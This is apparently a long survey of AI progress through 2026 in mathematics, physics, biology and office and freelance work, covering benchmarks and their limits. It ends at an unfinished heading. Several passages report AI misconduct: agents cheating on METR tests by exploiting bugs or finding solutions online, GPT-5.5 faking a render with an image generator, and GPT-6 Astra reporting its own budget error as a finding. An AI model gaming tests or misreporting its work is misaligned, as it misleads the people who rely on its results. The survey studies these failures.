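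OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) solves the problem by showing that the flow can blow up. In the solution, a vortex spirals inwards and becomes long and thin. Its core shrinks and speeds up, but its energy stays finite. A smooth outside force sets the fluid moving from rest, which the official problem statement allows.

OpenAI describes the work as follows.

1. On September 1, its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They set agents running a new, unreleased model on all the open ones and a few others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group.
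2. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others that they can blow up.
3. Nearly 100 agents solved an "easier" problem in about 50 hours. They proved that blowup can happen in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction).
4. The researchers now considered Navier–Stokes the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other prize problems and gave them the Euler result.
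5. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and share them. They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model.
6. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on September 5, 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put it into Lean and verify it.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the Navier–Stokes problem. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens they wrote on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, so the Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million. This is consistent with the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI executives mentioned to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

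Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours would use 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. Nobody knows how long mathematicians would have needed, so there is no sound way to turn the result into a time horizon.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. OpenAI says the agents found the proof themselves. But people chose the problems, saw that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes more promising, and decided when to pool the groups' ideas. OpenAI's agents also do little of this kind of planning in the company's own AI research.

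Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, disputes the credit. He had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and says that OpenAI took up their method after hearing of the unpublished work, according to a September report in Live Science. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It acknowledges that the pair came first on a version of the Euler problem with an outside force.

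OpenAI said in its announcement that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but did not rule it out. Live Science reports a firmer denial, that Buckmaster's prompts to OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. The mathematician Terence Tao reported that in November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of a stronger result, that blowup can happen with no outside force.

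### The October release

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes results on problems that had gone at least a decade without progress on the main question. By September 21, the new model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On October 6, after publishing smaller batches, the company released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems.

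Most of these results cost far less to produce than the Navier–Stokes proof. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average as about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert this very roughly into tokens and dollars.

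| | Navier–Stokes | Typical October result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | about 10,000 | 1 |
| Output | 130 billion tokens | 1 to 20 million tokens |
| Cost | millions of dollars | $100 to $1,000 |

The model made progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried, or about 9%. Of those 372, OpenAI counts 63% as fully solved (about 6% of all the problems tried) and says the model solved special cases of another 27%. Mathematicians had left these problems open, so 6% is remarkably high for a few hours of computing on each.

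Complete Lean proofs came with 42% of the results. People have to find any mistakes in the others, and some turned up quickly. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. By October 10, OpenAI had also repaired 14 other manuscripts, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. The withdrawn and repaired manuscripts make up 2.4% of the total, but four days is far too short to find every error.

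One of the most important results concerns the Riemann zeta function. Its zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the zeros that matter here have a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had never ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width along the edge of the region where they can lie. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

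This limits how far the number of primes below *x* can stray from the standard estimate, to roughly *x*^(7/8). For *x* = 10^16, that is about 10^14, compared with about 10^8 under the full hypothesis, ignoring smaller factors. The result has a Lean proof, and its formal statement is only nine lines long, so it is easy to compare with the original problem. The result did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure and probably took much more than three hours of computing. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens admits he had thought such a result "complete science fiction". Six weeks later, Alpöge proved the full Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models.

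In another paper, the model proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the release, so a mistake in either would undermine it, just as the sign error invalidated two further papers.

Many of the proofs seem to combine known methods in new ways. The zeta paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Roman Sauer, another mathematician quoted by Proofs and Prompts, found a favourite trick from Sauer's own papers in the solutions to two very different problems. A model that has learned most of the literature is well placed to make such connections. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, which disprove a general claim with a single case, so the model did much more than search for exceptions.

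OpenAI chose which problems to try and which results to publish. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides a more independent measure, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. By early December, AI systems and mathematicians had resolved 32 of the top 100 within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The ranking measures how much mathematicians discuss a problem, not how hard it is, but it shows that the problems resolved included well-known ones as well as neglected ones.

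Mathematics also involves more than solving problems. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that a proof becomes part of mathematics only after people have read, criticised and generalised it, and that hundreds of dense manuscripts use up the attention this requires. If one mathematician needed a week for each, reading all 722 would take about 14 years. Lean can check that a proof is correct, but it can't replace this reading. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for the results. He expects some uses to follow once mathematicians understand the ideas, and concedes that AI models might do that work too.

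### Theoretical physics

Physicists can check many calculations against a known number. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems that would typically take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring areas considerably longer. One requires an agent to find a paper about a black string (a stretched-out relative of a black hole) in five dimensions, adapt its equations to four, write a program to solve them and report a single number. A co-author of the black string paper needed about a day to do this.

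Agents worked without hints, both with and without web search.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without | Cost of all 50 with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $312 |

GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem, which gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. No other model solved that problem either. At first it seemed to have got several others wrong too, but the experts rechecked and found subtle errors in their own solutions. GPT-6 Astra's average cost was $2.33 per problem.

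Each model ran only once, and a score of 49 out of 50 is consistent with a true success rate between about 89% and nearly 100%. Some experts had also used AI tools to prepare their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that some answers had leaked. Removing web search had little effect, even though several problems depend on formulas from particular papers, which suggests that the models have memorised much of the physics literature.

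These are "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a known technique extends an earlier result. Much of the research is done before a physicist has such a problem, because someone has already built a theory, chosen a question about it and turned that question into a calculation. If the calculation proves too hard, a good physicist finds an easier one that is still interesting. Chandra and colleagues say that agents are poor at this, and that when asked for new problems, they tend to focus on details that people find dull. These observations come from the physicists' own experience and conversations, not from the test.

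*PHYRD* (2026) tests models on reproducing and extending published theoretical physics papers, which is closer to everyday research. In its "Discover" set of 29 tasks, each with several scored parts, GPT-5.6 Sol got 140 of 153 parts right, or 92%. DeepSeek v4 Pro got 85% and Qwen3.7-Max 63%. But GPT-5.6 Sol got every part right in only 22 tasks, so about one task in four contained at least one mistake that a user would have to find. The comparison doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or later models, which may do better.

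Longer research tasks also cost more. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on physics research from start to finish, GPT-6 Astra averaged 194 tool calls and $27 per task, nearly 12 times its average cost in TheoPhysEval. Half of its runs took about an hour or less, and one in 20 took over five hours.

### Biology and the laboratory

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does, and searching the same databases further may not reveal it.

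This discovery led to a dispute similar to the one over Navier–Stokes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, The New York Times reported. If Mestre is right about the guidance, the search is weaker evidence that agents can make discoveries on their own. Both disputes also raise the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work, which Axios raised about mathematics.

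Biologists have tested some other agents' ideas in the laboratory. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) combined agents that search the literature with one that analyses data, and used them to look for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The agents proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye to clear away waste, and suggested drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs on cells in a dish, and the agents analysed the results and chose what to try next. This process led to ripasudil, a drug doctors already prescribe for another eye disease. Ripasudil made the cells clear away more waste, but showing that it helps patients would take much more testing.

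In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*, Swanson, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a team of agents design 92 nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. In laboratory tests, two bound better to recent variants of the coronavirus while still binding to the original strain.

Agents are less reliable when they interpret results. For *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues asked independent scientists to check statements in reports written by an agent that reads papers and analyses data. The scientists judged 79% of the statements accurate, but only about 58% of those that combined findings into an interpretation.

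All three studies used 2025 models, and current ones would probably do better at reading and analysis. But a better model doesn't make cells grow faster. If laboratory work takes up eight months of a one-year project, agents that did everything else instantly would shorten the project by only a third. Repeated guessing is also much more expensive in a laboratory, because the 200 attempts that make a 2% success rate useful in mathematics would be 200 experiments.

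## Office and freelance work

Agents do about as well as professionals on one well-known test of office work, but on another, clients would reject most of what they produce. The two tests cover different kinds of work. Both rely on human judges because, although Lean can check a proof, no program can reliably tell whether a client would accept a floor plan.

### Four tests

OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, 30 for each. Professionals wrote the tasks, which take people about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a quote for a client, using a price list and international standards. Experts compare the agent's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or declare a tie. The best result in February 2026 was from GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, for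 a total of 74%, according to Brand and Burnham's (2026) review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law that each take experts about two hours. An agent might have to decide whether the data exposed in a security breach count as personal data under European law. It has no web access and must find the relevant documents in folders that also contain duplicates, half-finished projects and other clients' files. A language model then checks the answer against a list of facts. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in February, 30%. Mercor made tasks harder for AI models, so the score may understate how well agents would do on typical work in these professions.

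The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, which took the original freelancers 29 hours on average. Its main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index launched in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%.

Epoch AI tests agents on its own staff's work. For *How close is AI to taking my job*, an Epoch researcher tried to hand over several regular tasks to agents in February 2026, and the agents failed them all. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a larger trial that Epoch set up afterwards. The trial has 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Each model gets about as much background as a new employee, along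 with a workspace and a Google account. The model gets one attempt at each task and no human help.

In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%, which means that their work met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece. In November, Epoch tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

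| Test | Average human time | Who judges | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | Experts, comparing with a professional's work | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | A language model with a list of facts | 30% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | Trained evaluators, comparing with a freelancer's work | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| Epoch's trial | | Epoch, by its standards for staff | 65% of requirements (October 2026), no model up to standard (November 2026) |

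### Why the scores differ so much

GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of GDPval tasks but completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The freelance projects are about four times as long as the GDPval tasks, but length probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because agents do no worse on the index's long projects than on its short ones.

The type of work matters more. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, which the agent submits as text, spreadsheets or other office documents. The Remote Labor Index has more visual and audio work, such as 3D models, animations, product designs and music. One project, a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations of their features, took the freelancer 60 hours.

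In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the agents' few successes at launch included written reports, interactive charts, logos and sound editing. This test and GDPval therefore agree fairly well where they overlap. Most of the failures came from work that GDPval hardly covers. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 36%, corrupted files in 18% and inconsistencies in 15%. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems. One agent made an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. In other projects, a house changed its appearance from one view to the next.

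A person would notice such mistakes by watching the video or looking at the pictures. Many of the agents could not check their work this way, particularly in architecture, game development and web development. An agent that writes a report, by contrast, can reread it as text, the form language models handle best.

The standard also affects the score, especially in Epoch's trial. If a piece of work has 20 requirements and an agent has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, it will meet 95% of them on average, but all 20 only 36% of the time. Even an agent with a high average can therefore leave mistakes for someone to find and correct in most pieces of work.

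Some of those mistakes are serious. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fixing the budget would be easy, but a manager who didn't notice the error would draw the wrong conclusion from the experiment.

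Epoch also removes tasks that agents have learned to do. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. The finding that no model met the standard therefore applies only to the tasks Epoch kept, and doesn't mean that agents can't take over any of its work.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index don't reproduce the conditions of an office job, because each task comes with all the information the agent needs. Even a perfect score wouldn't show how well agents work when they have to find out what a client wants, which is one of several reasons for the gap between tests and real work.

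### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI, developed the index. They hired 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work. They checked 550 projects, added some from other sources and removed unsuitable ones, leaving 240. These projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work, worth about $144,000. The average price was $633, but half cost $200 or less.

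Each project has a written brief, any files the freelancer needed and the freelancer's finished work. An agent receives the brief and the files. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The evaluators take about 11 minutes on average, and in Mazeika and colleagues' first round they agreed 94% of the time. Agreement was easier when nearly all the agents' work was clearly bad, and Mazeika and colleagues expect it to fall as agents improve.

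The projects cover 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance platform. The index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, which is probably harder for agents. But it also leaves out back-end software development because evaluators can't easily inspect that work in a web browser, and agents do comparatively well at it. The automation rate is therefore not an estimate of the share of all remote work that agents could do.

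Manus, the best agent at launch, completed projects worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value. This is about half its automation rate (the share of projects it completed), so those projects were cheaper than average.

Mazeika and colleagues also calculate "autoflation", the percentage by which the total cost of the projects would fall if clients used an agent wherever it did an acceptable job for less:

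Autoflation = 1 − (C / H)

- **H** is the total cost of having freelancers do every project.
- **C** is the total cost when each project uses the cheapest acceptable option, either a freelancer or an agent.

This is a best case for the client. The formula excludes the cost of an agent's failed attempts and of the time someone spends checking its work, and it assumes the client can tell which projects to give to which agent.

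### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the newer results. The project counts in the table are calculated from the percentages.

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (at launch) | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
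| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The best rate rose more than sixfold in about nine months. With 240 projects, Fable 5's true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 21%, and the true rate behind the launch figure anywhere from 1% to 5%. These ranges are too far apart for chance to explain the rise.

Better models were only part of the reason. At launch, agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The three newest models had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip when the project required one, and a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs. They also used the coding scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, with an added tool for clicking and typing in ordinary programs.

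The new set-up also includes what the Center for AI Safety calls a worker-critic loop, because agents tend to overrate their own work.

1. A worker agent does the project.
2. A separate critic agent opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief, as a demanding client would.
3. The worker revises the project in response to the criticism.
4. The two repeat this until the critic is satisfied or the budget runs out.

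The Center for AI Safety says the loop improves results but does not say by how much. The fairest comparison is therefore between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which used the same scaffold and loop. Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects. Its limit was $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8, but the higher limit was mainly to make up for Fable 5's higher prices.

If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer's price. The actual cost was lower because most projects finished within the budget. But a client would still have to examine about six pieces of work to find one worth accepting.

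Many of the failures look much better than they used to. For one client, Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring around a different cut of stone. Its version was far better than earlier agents' attempts, but on closer inspection the prongs that hold the stone were crude. The Center for AI Safety shows three examples of Fable 5's work, none of which would pass as finished.

Anthropic and OpenAI have released several stronger models since these tests, and agents have become better at using ordinary programs, which was one of their main weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and needed about 75 minutes. The best current models would probably complete more than 15.8% of the freelance projects.

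### The faked render and the automated judge

One project asked for a floor plan of an apartment and realistic pictures of its redesigned bathroom. Architects make such pictures, called renders, from a 3D model, so they show the room as designed. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive render made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a misshapen block without surface textures. A client who looked only at the render might have accepted it and later discovered that the room in the picture was not in the design.

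Cases like this make it hard to replace human evaluators with AI. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opens both pieces of work in the appropriate programs and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The developers adjusted its strictness until it accepted about 3% of the work from four earlier models, close to the share human evaluators accepted, and then tried it on two new models.

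| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge overrated the new models by factors of 2.9 and 2.3. Even if it passed everything the human evaluators accepted, they had rejected about two-thirds of the GPT-5.5 work it passed.

The judge was appropriately strict with the earlier models, whose failures were often easy to see, such as missing files. As models improve, more of their mistakes are in details that an evaluator can find only by using the design software well, which agents still find difficult. A judge that was accurate for one generation of models can therefore be far too lenient with the next, making progress look faster than it is.

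It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), so it can help researchers tell which of two models is better. APEX-Agents also uses an AI judge but is less prone to this problem, because checking a list of facts in a short answer is much easier than inspecting a 3D model.

### Why a time horizon doesn't fit

The Center for AI Safety compared agents' success rates with the time freelancers reported spending on each project. The rates are flat or rise slightly as projects get longer.

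METR's formula produces absurd horizons when its slope β is close to zero, meaning that success hardly changes with project length. Suppose an agent completes 15.8% of projects at the median length of 11.5 hours. With a slope of 0.05, the formula puts its 50% horizon at about four microseconds. With a slope of −0.05, where success rises slightly with length, the agent would reach 50% only on projects that take a person about 15 million years.

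The time a person needs for one of these projects is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it, because the projects come from different fields. A skilled musician can transcribe a piece of music quickly, but current agents can't do it reliably. Agents can finish some digital art and programming work in minutes, when a person would need hours. Longer jobs may still be harder within a single field, as they are in software, but mixing the fields would hide this.

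The result is also imprecise because Fable 5 had only 38 successes, an average of fewer than ten per group if the projects were split into four equal groups by length. With so few successes, a moderate fall in the success rate as projects get longer could easily go undetected. The freelancers also estimated their own hours, though Brand and Burnham note that these estimates correlate well with their pay. Still, a slope as steep as METR's should be visible. At METR's average slope of 0.6, an agent that completed 30% of four-hour projects would complete only about 5.5% of 40-hour ones.

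### Crashing waves and rising tides

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) compares two ways AI could take over work. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from failing to succeeding on a small set of tasks, so the people who do them get little warning. In a rising tide, it improves more gradually on many tasks at once. The study finds that office work looks more like a rising tide, whereas METR's results look like a crashing wave that moves on to longer and longer tasks.

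The researchers started with O\*NET, the US jobs database, and used GPT-4 to select tasks where AI could cut the time needed by at least 10%. They then collected concrete examples of these tasks. Five language models from a pool of 41 responded to each example. People with experience of the job rated the responses, and a rating of at least 7 counted as a success. An early round covered more than 3,000 tasks and over 17,000 evaluations. The data have since grown to 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks, most of which take people between one and ten hours.

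In the early round, models succeeded on about 50% of three- to four-hour tasks in 2024 and about 65% by late 2025. METR's data imply a much larger increase over a similar period. On METR's revised suite, GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% chance of completing a 3.6-hour task. GPT-4o, from May 2024, would have had about a 4% chance, assuming its success rate fell with task length at the average slope in METR's data.

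| | Success on tasks of 3 to 4 hours, 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker evaluations | about 50% | about 65% |
| METR's curve | about 4% | about 50% |

The kinds of work and the standards for success explain much of this difference. METR's tasks usually require something that works, such as a program, and a single error can fail the whole attempt. A written response to an office task can be acceptable despite some weak points. The response also may not replace everything a person does in those three or four hours, such as finding the right documents or asking colleagues for information.

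The researchers also left out tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that AI would save little time, which probably removed many of the tasks that models do worst. If this removed more long tasks than short ones, success would appear to fall less with task length than it really does.

An average over thousands of tasks can also hide waves. If AI suddenly went from always failing to always succeeding on 15 of every 100 tasks, and did not change on the rest, the overall success rate would rise from 50% to 65%, but the people who do those 15 tasks would experience a wave. The gradual rise in the average therefore shows that progress was broad or well spread out, but it does not rule out abrupt changes in particular jobs.

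A newer test, ORGWorld, may show such a change. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes simulated nine-hour workdays in which responsibilities change and agents must follow an organisation's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of them and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models scored below 20%. If the weaker models are similar to the leading ones of several months ago, success on this kind of work has risen abruptly. Fable 5.2's score also contrasts with its failure to meet Epoch's standard, although a simulated organisation may accept work that a real employer would send back.

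The rising-tide result helps explain why people already use AI for so much office work. A model that produces an acceptable first version half the time can be useful if its work is quick to check. METR's tests are more informative about which long technical jobs people may soon be able to hand over completely.

### What people hand over at work

Records of use show which jobs people choose to give to AI. At Epoch, the chart-making task that dropped out of the trial became part of daily work, and Hong and colleagues say Epoch now partly automates it. Its designers still make the more difficult graphics. When Fable 5.1 tried one of these, it had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart cluttered with too much information.

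The Claude Code records described earlier also show people handing over more data analysis and writing. But these users had chosen a coding tool, so they are unlikely to be typical office workers.

Most evidence about the wider population is about how often people use AI. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has more than doubled, and describes a new tool for exploring ChatGPT use, based on data from 8.3 million messages. These data cover far more people than any of the tests, but they include private use as well as work. A rise in messages could mean that people are giving AI larger jobs or asking it more short questions.

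Companies could learn more by recording what happens after an agent finishes a task, including how long someone spends checking the work, what they correct and whether they use it. In Epoch's trial, an employee would have had to do this for every task. Fable 5.1's first version of a basic chart is usually good enough, so Epoch has started to use it.

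## Why agents do worse on real work than on tests

METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 implies that the model, released in February 2026, would complete about 70% of test tasks that take a person three hours. In October, newer agents at OpenAI finished only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. In tests, agents get all the information they need, face little of the mess of ordinary work, and succeed if their result passes a scoring program's checks. Some agents also cheat, which raises their scores without getting the work done.

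### Missing context

METR's tasks come with everything a skilled newcomer needs. Most jobs also draw on earlier conversations, familiarity with the code and knowledge that nobody has written down. METR therefore thinks the human completion times it uses are probably longer than an expert would need for similar work in their own job.

When METR timed people working on its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. At those ratios, Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon corresponds to work that takes a maintainer 40 minutes to 2 hours 24 minutes. So even if METR's measurement is right, an employee who expects the agent to take over 12 hours of their own work will be disappointed.

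Giving agents more background should help, but probably wouldn't close the whole gap. In Epoch's trial, models got about as much background as a new employee, and none met the standard for staff.

### Messy conditions

METR's original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks. METR also deliberately removes some of the mess from its tests. In January 2026, for example, it rewrote or dropped confusing tasks. This makes the test fairer, but employees get confusing instructions too, and part of their job is to notice the problem and ask for clarification.

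Tests built from real software projects keep more of the messiness of real work, so an agent can fail them without having made an engineering mistake. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI points out that programmers wrote the original problem descriptions for each other and often settled the details in long discussions. The description, the final code and the tests therefore don't always match.

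Strong models still have trouble with unclear work. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

### Passing the tests and satisfying a reviewer

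METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automatic scoring with a reviewer's judgement of the same work. METR took 18 tasks from two of the open-source projects in its first trial with developers. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts text without splitting a visible character, such as an emoji made up of several codes.

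An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the jobs, and METR scored its code with hidden tests that the human programmers had written. The agent passed in 38% of attempts (plus or minus 19 percentage points). METR's staff then read 15 of the attempts, including four that had passed, and judged that none was good enough for the project to use as it stood.

| Fault | Among 11 attempts that failed the tests | Among 4 that passed |
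|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Agent wrote too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Except for the fault in the first row, the faults were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed, though four attempts is a very small sample. Every attempt had at least three of the five faults.

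The main difference from the tests was the standard for success. Missing context probably doesn't explain this result, because both projects hold their discussions in public and METR checked that the descriptions were clear. The jobs weren't unusually hard either, since 38% is close to the rate expected from the model's one-hour horizon.

METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make an agent's attempt usable, and 26 minutes if the attempt had passed the tests. METR calls these estimates very rough, but if they are right, even an average attempt would have saved about 36 minutes of a 78-minute job, so repairs alone can't explain why developers in METR's trial were slower with AI. The developers also had to write instructions, wait for the results and read them.

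Both projects are large and have strict rules, the scaffold was basic, and METR's own staff did the reviewing. In a later METR study (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems, including 265 that had passed the benchmark's tests. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each solution.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%.

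The maintainers accepted about 37% of the AI solutions that had passed the tests, or 55% after this adjustment (calculated from METR's figures). METR concludes that they would reject roughly half of such solutions. Across all the problems, including those where the AI solution failed the tests, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test score. Some rejected solutions were badly written, while others broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the original fault.

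METR made the study more lenient by asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault in nearly all the code in the 2025 comparison. But it also put the agents at a disadvantage by giving them only one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which human contributors usually have. METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do better.

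Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI found such errors in its audit of SWE-bench Verified, but it had looked at problems its own model kept failing. METR checked 27 problems and found the error in one, so such errors probably close little of the gap.

The maintainers' acceptance rate also rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to four points a year, with a standard error of 12.

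### Work that requires judgement

A reviewer can at least run a program to see whether it works, but expert opinion is the only standard for some research work, such as choosing a question or rating an argument.

Kinniment and colleagues included work of this kind in METR's November 2026 update. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 had also used a set of rated conceptual arguments (METR, 2026).

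Models are getting better at designing tests, though. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Since none of the designs was useful, the bar is presumably lower than METR would need for its own work. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Progress is easier to see where a computer can score the result. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR based this mainly on the model's performance in a version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, along with information from Anthropic. It still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

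### Cheating

METR counts an agent as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In the 2025 comparison, for example, METR excluded attempts in which the agent found the human programmer's solution online.

A small amount of undetected cheating can greatly lengthen an agent's measured time horizon. On METR's curve, Opus 4.6 has a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task. If it passed another 10% of attempts at that length by cheating undetected, its measured success rate would be 50%, and its horizon would be 24 hours instead of 12. In real work, the same kind of cheating could leave the user with a program that passes its tests but doesn't do its job.

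METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in earlier public models, so differences in raw scores could partly reflect each model's tendency to cheat. METR believes the prompts in the scaffold can also affect cheating rates.

Strict scoring can also make an agent look weaker than it is. If METR marks a cheating run as a failure, the score doesn't show whether the agent could have done the task honestly.

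### Naam's comparison

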